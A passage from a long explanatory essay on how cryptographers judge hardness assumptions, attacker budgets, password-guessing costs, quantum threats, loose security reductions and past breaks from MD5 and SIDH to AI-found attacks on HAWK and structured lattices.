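|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.5% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| Initial doubt of 10% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Initial doubt of 60% | 17% | 11% | 6.9% |
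| Discovery rate of 0.02 a year | 22% | 4.0% | 19% |
| Half of all discoverers keep quiet | 14% | 5.4% | 8.7% |
| A further 10% chance of a weakness only AI can find | 19% | 12% | 7.9% |

The initial doubt has to come from the kind of evidence Barak and Castryck discuss, such as how much structure the problem has and what happened to similar problems. The discovery rate depends on who was looking. We can't infer it from 20 years without an attack, because that could happen whether the assumption is sound or just neglected. With a rate of 0.02 a year, which may be more realistic for an unfashionable problem, those 20 years reduce the doubt only from 30% to 22%.

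The last row matters most for AI. It assumes that people could never have found the additional weakness, and that AI finds it at the same rate as the other weaknesses. Twenty years of unsuccessful human searching are therefore no evidence against it. Its probability rises from 10% to 13.5%, because the unsuccessful searching makes the other kind of weakness less likely. Multiplying the search speed by ten treats AI as a larger team of the same researchers, which is wrong if AI has ideas that the researchers would not.

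Experts disagree about how much AI adds. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), on the Cryptography Engineering blog, Green observed that the attack on the HAWK signature scheme used no new mathematics and only applied known tools more thoroughly, which fits the picture of a faster search. Green expected ciphers and other messy designs to hold up fairly well, but thought too few people had studied the public-key problems, even RSA, for anyone to be certain about them. By October, Green was more pessimistic about both. Schneier was more optimistic in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (2026), citing cryptographers' habit of over-engineering their designs. Neither gave a number to replace the ten.

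The inputs for SHA-256 are fairly favourable. It has little structure, a visible record of partial attacks since its publication in 2002, and many users who would suffer from a break. Factoring has a longer history, but it also has more structure and a lower discovery rate, so its extra decades are weaker evidence than they appear. Alice's assumption starts with no history. Even if we generously give it the same initial doubt of 30%, the chance of a break in its first year of fast AI search is 19%. If it survives that year, the doubt is still 14%, and it falls that far only if someone runs the search.

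## Setting a limit on the attacker's computing power

Even if SHA-256 has no weakness, a thief with a stolen password file can still guess passwords. The proof for the login system covers only "feasible" attackers, so anyone who applies it to a real system has to specify how many operations an attacker can perform. That number rests on empirical assumptions about electricity, chips and budgets.

### From watts to operations

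The available energy limits an attacker's computing power. *Modeling the security of cryptography, part 1*, a set of slides by Bernstein from about 2013, calculates how much computing an attacker could do with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The Earth receives about 2<sup>57</sup> watts from the Sun, and good mass-market chips performed about 2<sup>68</sup> bit operations per year for each watt, where a bit operation is a single step such as the AND of two bits. An attacker who used all that sunlight to run such chips would get 2<sup>57</sup> × 2<sup>68</sup> = 2<sup>125</sup> bit operations a year.

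Because nobody can use all the sunlight but chips improve, Bernstein allowed the attacker a thousandth of the power that reaches the Earth's surface, or 2<sup>46</sup> watts, and chips a thousand times better. This is about four times the power the whole world uses, and with those chips it allows 2<sup>124</sup> bit operations a year. Bernstein thought it safe to call any larger computation intractable. Testing one key of AES-128, the standard cipher with 128-bit keys, takes more than 2<sup>13</sup> bit operations. The attacker could therefore test fewer than 2<sup>111</sup> keys a year, and would have less than one chance in 131,000 of finding a particular key in that time.

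The allowance for better chips was meant only for the short term, and specialised hardware has probably used it up. A recent Bitcoin-mining chip uses about 15 joules to compute a trillion hashes. Each hash takes roughly 2<sup>18</sup> bit operations, so the chip performs nearly 2<sup>79</sup> bit operations per year per watt. The allowance for power is still generous, because it assumes four times the world's energy supply, far more than any attacker has.

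Physics also sets a limit that does not depend on how good chips are. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so one watt is enough for at most 2<sup>93</sup> erasures a year, and all the sunlight reaching the Earth is enough for about 2<sup>150</sup>. If each guess erased just one bit, trying 2<sup>256</sup> inputs with all that sunlight would take about 2<sup>106</sup> years. A computer at three degrees above absolute zero could make 100 times as many erasures with the same energy. The limit would not apply to a computer that never erased anything, but nobody has built a useful one.

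Energy limits only cap the number of operations. They are no help if the attacker has an algorithm that needs fewer.

### What attacks have cost

Most attackers have far less than 2<sup>46</sup> watts, and for them a limit in money is more useful. Smart and Thomé (2021), in *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes*, trace the price of breaking DES, an older standard cipher with 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for about $200,000 that found DES keys by trying them. By 2006 researchers had a machine for about $10,000 that took 6.4 days per key. In 2018, finding one key on computers rented from Amazon would have cost an estimated $4,500. The same method of estimation put the price of finding an AES-128 key at about 10<sup>25</sup> dollars, roughly a hundred billion times the world's yearly output.

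A demonstration shows how much money is enough for an attack, but a better attacker may need much less. *Renting the Cracking Machine* (2026) tested a DES search on 37 rented machines, which together tried 108 million keys a second. At that speed an average search would take 10.6 years and cost about $1.2 million, more than 250 times the 2018 estimate. The most likely explanation is a slower program. A designer who took $1.2 million as the least an attacker must spend would have overestimated the minimum by at least eight bits. Money is a better measure than time for this kind of search because doubling the number of machines halves the time but leaves the price about the same.

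The Bitcoin network is probably the largest guessing machine ever built. Its members compete to find inputs with unusual hash values, and in 2020 they tried about 2<sup>66</sup> inputs a second, each of which takes two SHA-256 computations. Smart and Thomé calculate that the whole network would need about 2<sup>36</sup> (70 billion) years to find a SHA-256 collision by brute force. At the same rate of 2<sup>67</sup> SHA-256 computations a second, trying every 80-bit password would take only 2<sup>13</sup> seconds, a little over two hours. Mining chips can't search password files, but a government that spent as much as the miners could order chips that can.

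### How long a password lasts

The thief's speed depends on the hash function the server uses. The table shows how long it takes to try every password of a given strength at two illustrative speeds. The faster speed is close to what the Namur machine achieved with plain SHA-256, and the slower speed is plausible for a hash function designed to be slow. On average the thief succeeds in half the time shown.

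| Password entropy | At 10<sup>10</sup> guesses a second | At 10<sup>4</sup> guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 0.1 seconds | 30 hours |
| 40 bits | 2 minutes | 3.5 years |
| 50 bits | 31 hours | 3,600 years |
| 80 bits | 4 million years | 4 trillion years |

Making the hash a million times slower has the same effect as adding 20 bits of entropy to the password, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. Four more random characters could also add those 20 bits. The server cannot slow the hash much further, since it has to compute the same function at every login. Even with the slow hash, an attacker can find a 30-bit password within two days. If the password has 80 bits, plain SHA-256 is enough against a thief with one machine.

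The assumptions for the login system included a limit of 2<sup>60</sup> guesses. One machine at the faster speed can make that many in under four years, and hardware on the scale of the Bitcoin network would need less than a hundredth of a second. The limit is reasonable if the attacker is a petty thief and the passwords are hashed with plain SHA-256, but it is too low for an intelligence agency. If the passwords have 80 bits, an attacker who makes 2<sup>60</sup> guesses succeeds with a probability of about one in a million. A designer who expects a stronger attacker can raise the limit and recalculate this probability.

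### Attacking many keys at once

Bernstein's one chance in 131,000 applies to one key. If a million people encrypt the same known text, each with their own AES-128 key, each guess tests everybody's key, as with an unsalted password file. Over 64 years, the chance for each key rises to about 2<sup>−11</sup>, and with 2<sup>20</sup> keys the attacker can expect to find up to 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512. Only an attacker with four times the world's energy supply could do this, but the example shows that a comfortable margin can disappear when the numbers of targets and years both grow. Using 256-bit keys restores the margin.

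Attacks on RSA use the number field sieve, the best known method for factoring large numbers, rather than trying keys one by one. In September 2026 a team at the AI company Cognition used it to factor RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. According to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), this took 13.5 years of graphics-processor time, worth roughly $400,000. AI did much of the programming, but the algorithm was standard. *New RSA number factored* gives a security level of 74 bits for a key of this size. That is consistent with the reported processor time if each processor performed about 45 trillion operations a second, which is realistic. The usual estimate for a 1024-bit key is 80 bits, or 64 times as much work. That suggests a cost of about $26 million, close to the $30 million in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation*.

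An attacker who wants to break many keys of the same length can share some of the work. The number field sieve looks for pairs of numbers that both break up into small primes. The attacker can arrange for one number in each pair not to depend on the key, then do that half of the search once for all the keys. In *Batch NFS*, Bernstein and Lange (2014) measured work as the size of the machine multiplied by its running time. They estimated the work per key as L<sup>1.704</sup>, compared with L<sup>1.976</sup> for a key attacked alone. L grows with the length of the key and is about 2<sup>45</sup> for 1024 bits. Taken literally, the formulas imply about 5,000 times less work per key in a batch of some six million 1024-bit keys. But they are asymptotic and leave out terms that could change the result greatly at that length.

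Google DeepMind announced a more concrete estimate on 6 November 2026. Its AI agents, guided by researchers including Heninger and Thomé, found a new way to share the work of breaking many keys. Antipov's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026) reports that the preparation costs about as much as breaking one key, after which each further 1024-bit key costs about a thirtieth as much. If breaking a single key costs C, breaking a thousand costs C + 1000C/30, or about 34C, instead of 1000C. At $30 million for a single key, that is about $1 million each. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) says the comparison is with earlier methods for breaking keys in bulk, in which case each key would be cheaper still. Nobody has yet run the method, so the factor of 30 comes from a mathematical model. According to DeepMind, keys of 2048 bits or more remain safe.

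A website whose secrets are worth $5 million cannot rule out a thief spending $30 million to factor its 1024-bit key if a thousand other sites have keys of the same length, because the thief can spread the cost across all of them.

The computation an attacker needs also depends on what else the attacker can access. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes how researchers forged signatures under a 1024-bit RSA key in September 2026 without factoring it. DeepMind's agents repeated the attack on a simulated signing device and needed 391 years of processor-core time, while factoring the key would take at least 500,000 years of core time. The attacker must first get the device to sign about four billion numbers. A device that signs a thousand numbers a second would do this in 46 days, but one limited to a single signature a second would take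 127 years. Antipov adds that the attack does not work if the device hashes each message itself. A limit on the attacker's operations is therefore incomplete without a limit on signing requests, which the device's owner can enforce.

### Secrets that must last for decades

An attacker can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it when computers are better. A login key only has to resist attack while the server accepts it, but medical records may need protection for a lifetime.

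The 15-million-fold speed-up in password guessing since 1978, a doubling about every two years, gives a rough idea of how much margin this requires. If that rate continued, data that must stay secret for 30 years would need 15 extra bits, and data that must stay secret for 50 years would need 25. The energy limits prevent the trend from continuing indefinitely, so this is a cautious estimate for a cipher whose best attack is guessing.

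Public-key encryption needs a larger security margin because attacks on it have improved as well. In 1978 the designers of RSA estimated that factoring a 100-digit number would take about a century of computing. Smart and Thomé note that numbers of this size remained secure for barely a decade. They add that 512-bit RSA keys were still widespread in 2000, the year after researchers factored one. A limit on the attacker's computing power goes out of date, and someone has to be responsible for replacing the keys when it does.

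### Quantum computers

The same 30-year secret has to stay safe from any quantum computer built in the next 30 years. How much this matters depends on which algorithm the attacker can use.

Grover's algorithm searches through N possibilities in about 0.8 × √N steps, so an 80-bit password takes about 2<sup>40</sup> steps and an AES-128 key about 2<sup>64</sup>. If a quantum computer could do each step in a microsecond, which is a very generous assumption, it would find the password in about ten days and the AES key in about 460,000 years. Adding machines helps much less than it does with ordinary guessing, because a hundred quantum computers finish only ten times sooner. To find the AES key in a year, the attacker would need about 200 billion of them. Because the steps have to run one after another, the common claim that Grover's algorithm halves the security level overstates the danger for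 AES-128.

Shor's algorithm is a much greater threat. It factors numbers and computes discrete logarithms in polynomial time, so a somewhat longer RSA key gives little protection. RSA's security therefore depends on attackers being unable to build a large enough quantum computer. Researchers estimate the required size in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and most of the qubits correct errors. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google projected that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take around 20 million qubits. In May 2025 he lowered his estimate to under a million noisy qubits running for less than a week, as described in The Quantum Insider's *Google Researcher Lowers Quantum Bar to Crack RSA Encryption* (2025).

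In October 2026 the French company Alice & Bob published an estimate of 22,593 qubits and three days, which Ivezic (2026) examines in *Alice & Bob*. The company assumes "cat qubits", a design that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error in the hardware itself, so the estimate is not a straightforward improvement by a factor of 40. Its usefulness depends on whether engineers can make thousands of good cat qubits. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that results from Google and the start-up Oratomic may also bring forward the threat to elliptic curves.

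Actual machines are still far from these figures. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks attacks on RSA, lists 21 as the largest number that anyone has factored with Shor's algorithm. But the estimates fell from 20 million qubits to under a million in six years without any change in the hardware Gidney assumed to be possible, so forecasters have to track the estimates as well as the machines. NIST plans to deprecate 2048-bit RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035. Those dates are too late for data that must stay secret until 2056 if someone is recording it now. The main replacements use structured lattices, which are regular grids of points with extra algebraic symmetry, and there is now a new quantum algorithm against these too.

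### What a loose reduction loses

The numbers so far estimate how much computation it takes to solve a hard problem. A reduction turns that estimate into a guarantee about the scheme, but the guarantee can be weaker than the estimate. The login proof, for example, lost a factor of N when the thief could break into any of N accounts. Cryptographers call a reduction loose if it loses a large factor like this, and tight if it loses almost nothing.

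In a simple kind of RSA signature, for example, the signer hashes the message to a number y about as long as the key, then uses the private key to find the signature x, which is the number that RSA encrypts to y. The proof treats the hash function as a random oracle and turns a forger into a program that solves the RSA problem for a given y.

The reduction runs the forger's program and answers its oracle queries. It answers one randomly chosen query with y. For every other query, it picks some x, encrypts it and answers with the result, so it already has x as the signature if the forger requests one. If the forger then signs the message whose hash is y, that signature is the solution the reduction needs. But if the forger makes 2<sup>60</sup> queries, the chance that it picks that message is only 1 in 2<sup>60</sup>.

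By the usual estimate, a 2048-bit RSA key has a security level of 112 bits. The proof loses 60 of them, so it rules out only forgers who use fewer than about 2<sup>52</sup> operations. The Namur machine would make that many guesses in four and a half days. To get a guarantee of 112 bits, the designer needs an RSA problem with a level of 172 bits. Standard tables give 128 bits for a 3,072-bit key and 192 bits for a 7,680-bit one, so the key would have to be between those two lengths.

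In 2000 Jean-Sébastien Coron found a better proof for the same scheme. His reduction puts a disguised y in a small share of its answers instead of just one. The share has to be small because the reduction can't sign those messages if the forger asks it to. But a forger can ask for far fewer signatures than hashes, since only the real signer can produce signatures. With 2<sup>30</sup> signatures, the loss is about 2<sup>31</sup> and the guarantee rises to 81 bits. The scheme and the assumption were the same, so about 29 of the lost bits were due to the first proof.

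Most designers ignore the loss. Smart and Thomé explain that people usually rely on proofs to validate a design but choose key sizes based on the best known attacks. This is defensible, but it adds the assumption that no attack on the scheme takes much less computation than solving the hard problem.

This assumption was false for FrodoKEM, a lattice-based method of sending a secret key that its designers presented as especially conservative. Its smallest version encrypted a random 128-bit message, and the ciphertext depended only on that message and the public key. An attacker who collects 2<sup>40</sup> ciphertexts sent to one public key can encrypt guesses until one matches any of them, which takes about 2<sup>88</sup> guesses instead of 2<sup>128</sup> and doesn't require solving the lattice problem. The designers renamed this version "ephemeral FrodoKEM" and issued a new one with a salt,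 the remedy Unix used for its password file.

Bernstein, who found the problem, used it in June 2026 to criticise claims about ML-KEM, the main post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys. The cr.yp.to blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) notes that the official documentation of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, opens by saying that its security is based on a lattice problem called MLWE. But page 19 describes the reduction from MLWE as "non-tight" without giving the size of the loss. Bernstein suspects that the loss is frighteningly large.

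Bernstein was responding to a defender of ML-KEM, who had argued that no known attack exploits the extra structure of its lattices at the sizes in use. Bernstein cited a February 2026 paper that claims to do so and saves a few bits. The defender had also mentioned a worst-case proof like Ajtai's, while conceding that it was asymptotic. Bernstein replied that the best complete proof of this kind, for a simpler setting, works only in dimensions far above 10,000, while ML-KEM's largest dimension is 1,024.

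Bernstein, who helped design competing schemes, is right about what the proofs establish, as the admission on page 19 shows. But a loose reduction is not an attack, and the FrodoKEM attack does not carry over to ML-KEM. ML-KEM encrypts 256-bit messages, so an attacker with 2<sup>40</sup> ciphertexts would still need about 2<sup>216</sup> guesses. So ML-KEM's security level is based on the best known attacks, and its proof does not guarantee that level at the sizes people use.

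### Errors in published attack costs

Designers who rely on an estimate of the resources needed for the best known attack need to know that it was calculated correctly. Bernstein and Chou, in *CryptAttackTester*, list a series of published estimates that were wrong, most of them in peer-reviewed papers at leading venues. For example, a 2017 paper described a quantum method for finding collisions in an n-bit hash function and estimated the resources needed, counting both time and memory, at 2<sup>12n/25</sup>. For SHA-256 this is about 2<sup>123</sup>, less than the 2<sup>128</sup> for an ordinary search. The exponent should have been 13n/25, which gives about 2<sup>133</sup>, so the quantum method was worse than the ordinary one.

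Another error affected an estimate about lattices. In 2019 researchers estimated that a quantum attack on a structured lattice problem would not beat a standard method below a dimension of about 6,000, which they found reassuring. Two years later they lowered the figure to 2,000 because a team had found a wrong sign in the analysis.

Computer-checked proofs would not catch most of these errors, since the running times of the best attacks are usually conjectures supported by experiments. Bernstein and Chou instead wrote software that requires a complete description of an attack, down to individual bit operations, along with formulas for how much computation it takes and its chance of success. The software runs the attack on small examples and compares the results with the formulas. For attacks on McEliece, an encryption scheme from 1978 that relies on error-correcting codes, they found that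 earlier analyses had left out steps and so underestimated the computation by roughly 10 bits, a factor of about 1,000, which made McEliece look weaker than it is.

Bernstein and Chou also checked the simplest attack, trying AES-128 keys. NIST had estimated that this takes 2<sup>143</sup> operations, and used that number as the minimum security level when it chose post-quantum standards. Their attack needs fewer than 2<sup>141.89</sup> bit operations in the median case, less than half as many. The difference has no practical importance for AES, because both numbers are far beyond what Bernstein's sunlit attacker could do in a year. But it matters for the schemes that NIST compared with AES, since some of its decisions depended on very close comparisons with 2<sup>143</sup>. When estimates can be wrong by ten bits, a scheme that passes by one or two bits may actually be below the minimum.

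## Revising an assumption after it comes under attack

When researchers publish a new attack, everyone who relies on the assumption has to work out what has changed for them. The word "broken" is little help, because cryptographers use it both for a stolen private key and for an attack slightly faster than guessing. Four facts about an attack are more useful:

- the property that fails, since a hash function can lose one property and keep another
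- the size at which it fails, since researchers often attack a reduced version
- the cost in computation, money and access to the victim's system
- the other systems and proofs that relied on the same property.

### Gradual failure: MD5 and SHA-1

MD5, which Ronald Rivest designed in 1991, produces 128-bit hashes, so guessing finds a preimage after about 2<sup>128</sup> tries. A collision takes only about 2<sup>64</sup> because the attacker can compare every pair of hashes computed so far. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in the core of MD5 after changing its starting value. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found collisions in the unmodified function in 2004, and later improvements reduced the work to the 2<sup>16</sup> operations cited in the Namur text. Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki's 2009 preimage attack, the best published, needs about 2<sup>123</sup> operations, which would take Bernstein's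 sunlit attacker thousands of years.

Wang's first collisions were pairs of meaningless strings, and it was not obvious how a criminal could use them. Marc Stevens and colleagues then learned to choose two different beginnings and compute endings that made the hashes match. In 2008 their team used this against web certificates, which are signed statements of which public key belongs to which site. They built two certificates with the same MD5 hash, a computation that took a cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles a day or two. One was an ordinary certificate, and the other let its holder issue certificates for any site. They asked a certificate authority to sign the ordinary one, and the signature was valid for both.

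The team also had to predict the certificate's serial number, which was possible because the authority numbered its certificates in order. A random serial number would have stopped the attack even with MD5, and authorities now have to include at least 64 random bits in each one. In 2012 investigators found that the spying malware Flame had used an MD5 collision to make its code look as if Microsoft had signed it. Microsoft was still using MD5 in one licensing service, 16 years after Dobbertin's result.

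The login system does not need collision resistance, so none of this affects its proof. But the 1996 proof of HMAC, a standard way to authenticate messages with a shared key, did assume that a form of collision was hard to find, and the attacks on MD5 made that assumption false. That left HMAC without a valid proof, although nobody could forge its messages. In 2006 Mihir Bellare published a new proof that assumes only that the hash function's core behaves like a pseudorandom function. After an attack, it is worth checking whether a proof needs the assumption that failed.

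SHA-1 followed the same course more slowly. Its outputs are 160 bits long, so plain guessing finds a collision after about 2<sup>80</sup> hashes. In 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that would take 2<sup>69</sup>. In 2017 Stevens and colleagues published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, a collision that took about 2<sup>63</sup> computations to find. Three years later Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a collision with two chosen beginnings, the more dangerous kind, using graphics processors rented for about $75,000. Finding preimages for SHA-1 is still infeasible. Users had 12 years' warning before the first collision, and NIST has given US agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using the function.

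### Sudden failure: SIDH and Rainbow

David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH in 2011 as a way for two people to agree on a key that a quantum computer could not find. Each person's secret is a map, called an isogeny, from one public elliptic curve to another. Finding a map between two given curves seems to be hard. But to arrive at the same key, each person must also publish where their secret map sends certain fixed points.

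In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed that the map can be recovered from these extra points. They used a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997 for other purposes. Earlier that month NIST had advanced SIKE, an encryption scheme built on SIDH, to the fourth round of its post-quantum competition. Castryck and Decru's program, running on one processor core, recovered the key of the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour and the key of the largest in about 21 hours. The designers had meant the largest version to be about 2<sup>128</sup> times harder to break than the smallest, but the attack took only about 20 times as long, so no practical increase in key size could repair the scheme.

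The attack on SIDH did not solve the general problem of finding an isogeny between two curves. It also did not affect SQIsign, a signature scheme that uses isogenies but does not publish the extra points that SIDH published. SIDH's assumption was about both the curves and these points, much as the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption is about a power together with many further powers. In both cases the scheme needed the extra information to work, and the attacker used it too. There had been a warning in 2017, when Christophe Petit used the extra points to break unbalanced versions of SIDH that nobody had proposed to use.

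Rainbow failed five months before SIDH. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt had designed Rainbow in 2005, and it was one of three signature schemes still in the final round of NIST's competition. A Rainbow public key is a system of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and a signature is a solution to that system. The equations have a hidden layered structure that lets the signer find solutions. Ward Beullens found a way to recover the private key for the smallest parameters in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

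Beullens's attack takes exponential time, so larger keys would have made Rainbow safe from it. But Rainbow was designed to be more efficient than unbalanced oil and vinegar, a scheme from 1999, and larger keys would have defeated that purpose. Rainbow added layers to the older scheme, and the attack exploits those layers, so it does not apply to the original. Users were therefore better off with unbalanced oil and vinegar, which its supporters entered in NIST's next competition. Rainbow had gone unbroken for 17 years, but this was weak evidence of its security because few people had studied the layers closely.

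### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate in that next competition. Its public key describes a lattice that is a rotated copy of an ordinary grid, and the private key is the rotation. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not settled whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, which had been through two rounds of official expert review over two years. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of the model worked together, and one dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. Human reviewers may also have dismissed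 the idea without writing it down.

The attack recovers the private key, so the attacker can sign anything. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge, the expected number of operations fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports a running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The same server would have needed about 28,000 years for 2<sup>64</sup> operations.

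The versions of HAWK meant for real use remain impractical to attack, according to Anthropic, but they have lost about half their bits of security. Doubling the key size would restore them. Green points out on the blog Cryptography Engineering that the whole case for HAWK was its greater efficiency than the alternatives, so this repair would remove the reason to choose it. Green concludes that HAWK will very likely not become a standard. The attack does not work on other lattice schemes, because it uses a symmetry of HAWK's particular lattice.

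Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovers a key. Anthropic's announcement also included an attack on a weakened AES-128 with seven of its ten rounds. This attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones of its kind, but nobody can run it because it still takes about 2<sup>89</sup> operations and requires the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages chosen by the attacker. Claude found the attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was right. AES users don't need to do anything in response, because the attack requires so much computation and data and applies only to the weakened version.

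### A false alarm about lattices

On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. Many post-quantum schemes rely on LWE or a structured version of it. Eight days later Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a mistake in one step. In a note on the paper, reproduced in Schneier's *new lattice cryptanalytic technique* (2024), Chen thanked them and conceded that the main claim no longer held. Cryptography Engineering's *A quick post on Chen's algorithm* adds that Chen did not know how to fix the mistake.

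During those eight days, few people could judge the proof, but others could still check which error sizes the algorithm could handle. According to Chen's paper, it needed errors much smaller, relative to the other numbers in the equations, than those in practical encryption schemes. A correct proof would therefore not have broken ML-KEM, but it would have made a later break much more likely and given designers reason to start preparing.

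Finding the mistake in Chen's attack did not restore all the confidence people had in lattices before April. In *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2024) observed that researchers had spent decades attacking lattices with ordinary computers but much less time on quantum attacks. Lattices are periodic, and Shor's algorithm breaks RSA by finding a hidden period. Chen's failed attempt drew attention to how little anyone had explored quantum attacks on lattices.

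Another false alarm came from a quantum algorithm by Simon, which critics also rejected. While the question was open, fprox's blog post *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* listed what would fail if the claim were true. The list included ML-KEM, the signature standard ML-DSA, and schemes for computing on encrypted data. It left out signatures that use only hash functions and encryption that uses error-correcting codes. The blogger later added "No!" to the title. Making such a list doesn't require understanding the proof, and the list is just as useful for the next claim.

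### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Exhaustive search tries up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. The hypothesis is, roughly, that every algorithm takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps on some inputs, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it on 26 October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time is about 2 to the power n log log n / √(log n), ignoring constant factors in the exponent. The ratio of that exponent to n approaches zero as n grows.

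The exponent falls extremely slowly relative to n. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is still about 0.97n. Halving it to 0.5n takes 2<sup>256</sup> variables, about a thousandth of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The bound that OpenAI checked in Lean is slightly weaker, with log log n squared, and on the same assumptions it offers no gain until n reaches 2<sup>65,536</sup>.

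In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own choice of settings to work out how large an input must be before the algorithm stops trying every combination. The version with the best bound uses exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses. The simpler version in the main text does so up to 2 to the power 10<sup>10</sup> variables. Szeider concludes that the algorithm does nothing new on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

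For theorists, however, the refutation removes the support from every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis. Many of those results would survive, with slightly smaller bounds, under the weaker assumption that 3-SAT takes more than 2 to the power n<sup>0.99</sup> steps. The new algorithm does not contradict this assumption, because n log log n / √(log n) eventually exceeds n<sup>0.99</sup>. The drawback is that supporters of the weaker assumption would have adopted it only because the stronger one failed.

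The refutation does not show that P = NP, since a running time can be below 2<sup>cn</sup> for every c and still far above any polynomial. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives 2<sup>√n</sup> as an example. The refutation does not break any encryption by itself either. Researchers have since used it to build attacks on structured lattices that run in slightly less than exponential time on ordinary computers. With OpenAI's current algorithm, these attacks are also no better than exhaustive search at any practical size.

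### A quantum attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices by an internal research version of Claude. One contains a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, including the kind used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Two weeks before the release, the company had shared the results with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of outside cryptographers. CIRG published its own assessment on the day of the release.

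A structured lattice consists of blocks with n rows each. A block's symmetry lets a computer work out every row from the first, so a key can store n numbers per block instead of n<sup>2</sup>. The number n is called the degree, and the number of blocks along each side is the rank, k. ML-KEM has three versions, with ranks of 2, 3 and 4, and all use n = 256 so that they can share the same arithmetic code.

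Before November, the best practical attacks on structured lattices did not use the symmetry. Their running time grows exponentially with the total size, n × k. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new algorithm takes time n<sup>poly(k) log n</sup>, where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank this is n<sup>O(log n)</sup>, a quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2<sup>n</sup>.

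The expression n<sup>log n</sup> leaves out two factors in the exponent, the polynomial in k and the constant hidden by the O, which can make the computation infeasible. For n = 256, the base-2 logarithm is 8, so n<sup>log n</sup> is 256<sup>8</sup>, or 2<sup>64</sup>, and a computation of that size is feasible. If the omitted factors multiply the exponent by 16, the result is 2<sup>1024</sup>. If the polynomial were k<sup>4</sup>, for example, a rank of 2 would be enough to do that.

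CIRG estimated, with the help of AI models, that the new algorithm would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations to break the smallest version of ML-KEM, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. That version is supposed to be as hard to break as AES-128, so an attacker would do better to use the older algorithms, which are themselves infeasible to run. Even if the estimate were too high by a factor of 2<sup>800</sup>, ML-KEM's security level would stay the same.

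ML-KEM also benefits from how it reaches higher security levels. Like ML-DSA, it adds blocks, which raises the rank and makes the new attack much slower. If a designer instead doubled n from 256 to 512 and kept the rank fixed, the bits of security against the older attacks would roughly double. Against the new attack, they would rise only about 27%, because (log n)<sup>2</sup> rises from 64 to 81. FN-DSA, another lattice signature scheme on its way to becoming a standard, reaches its higher security level by increasing n from 512 to 1,024, the kind of change that favors the new attack. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, nevertheless finds no threat to FN-DSA, because all these values of n are much smaller than the attack requires.

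### Why confidence moved anyway

*Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic still rates ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available. But *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company is now "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. Both positions make sense. People who relied on ML-KEM had assumed both that lattice problems are hard and that the extra symmetry does not help an attacker. The new algorithm shows that the symmetry helps a great deal for large enough n. Nobody knows of a quantum attack that benefits from it in this way at n = 256, but there is no longer a general reason to expect that none exists.

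CIRG expects researchers to improve the algorithm soon but does not know whether it will ever become practical against real key sizes. The earlier cases don't settle this. The number of operations needed to find a SHA-1 collision fell by a factor of about 64 between 2005 and 2017, which was enough to make collisions practical. A similar improvement to an attack that needs 2<sup>1000</sup> operations would leave it impractical. The danger is a new idea that removes most of the exponent, and past rates of improvement are little help in predicting when one will arrive.

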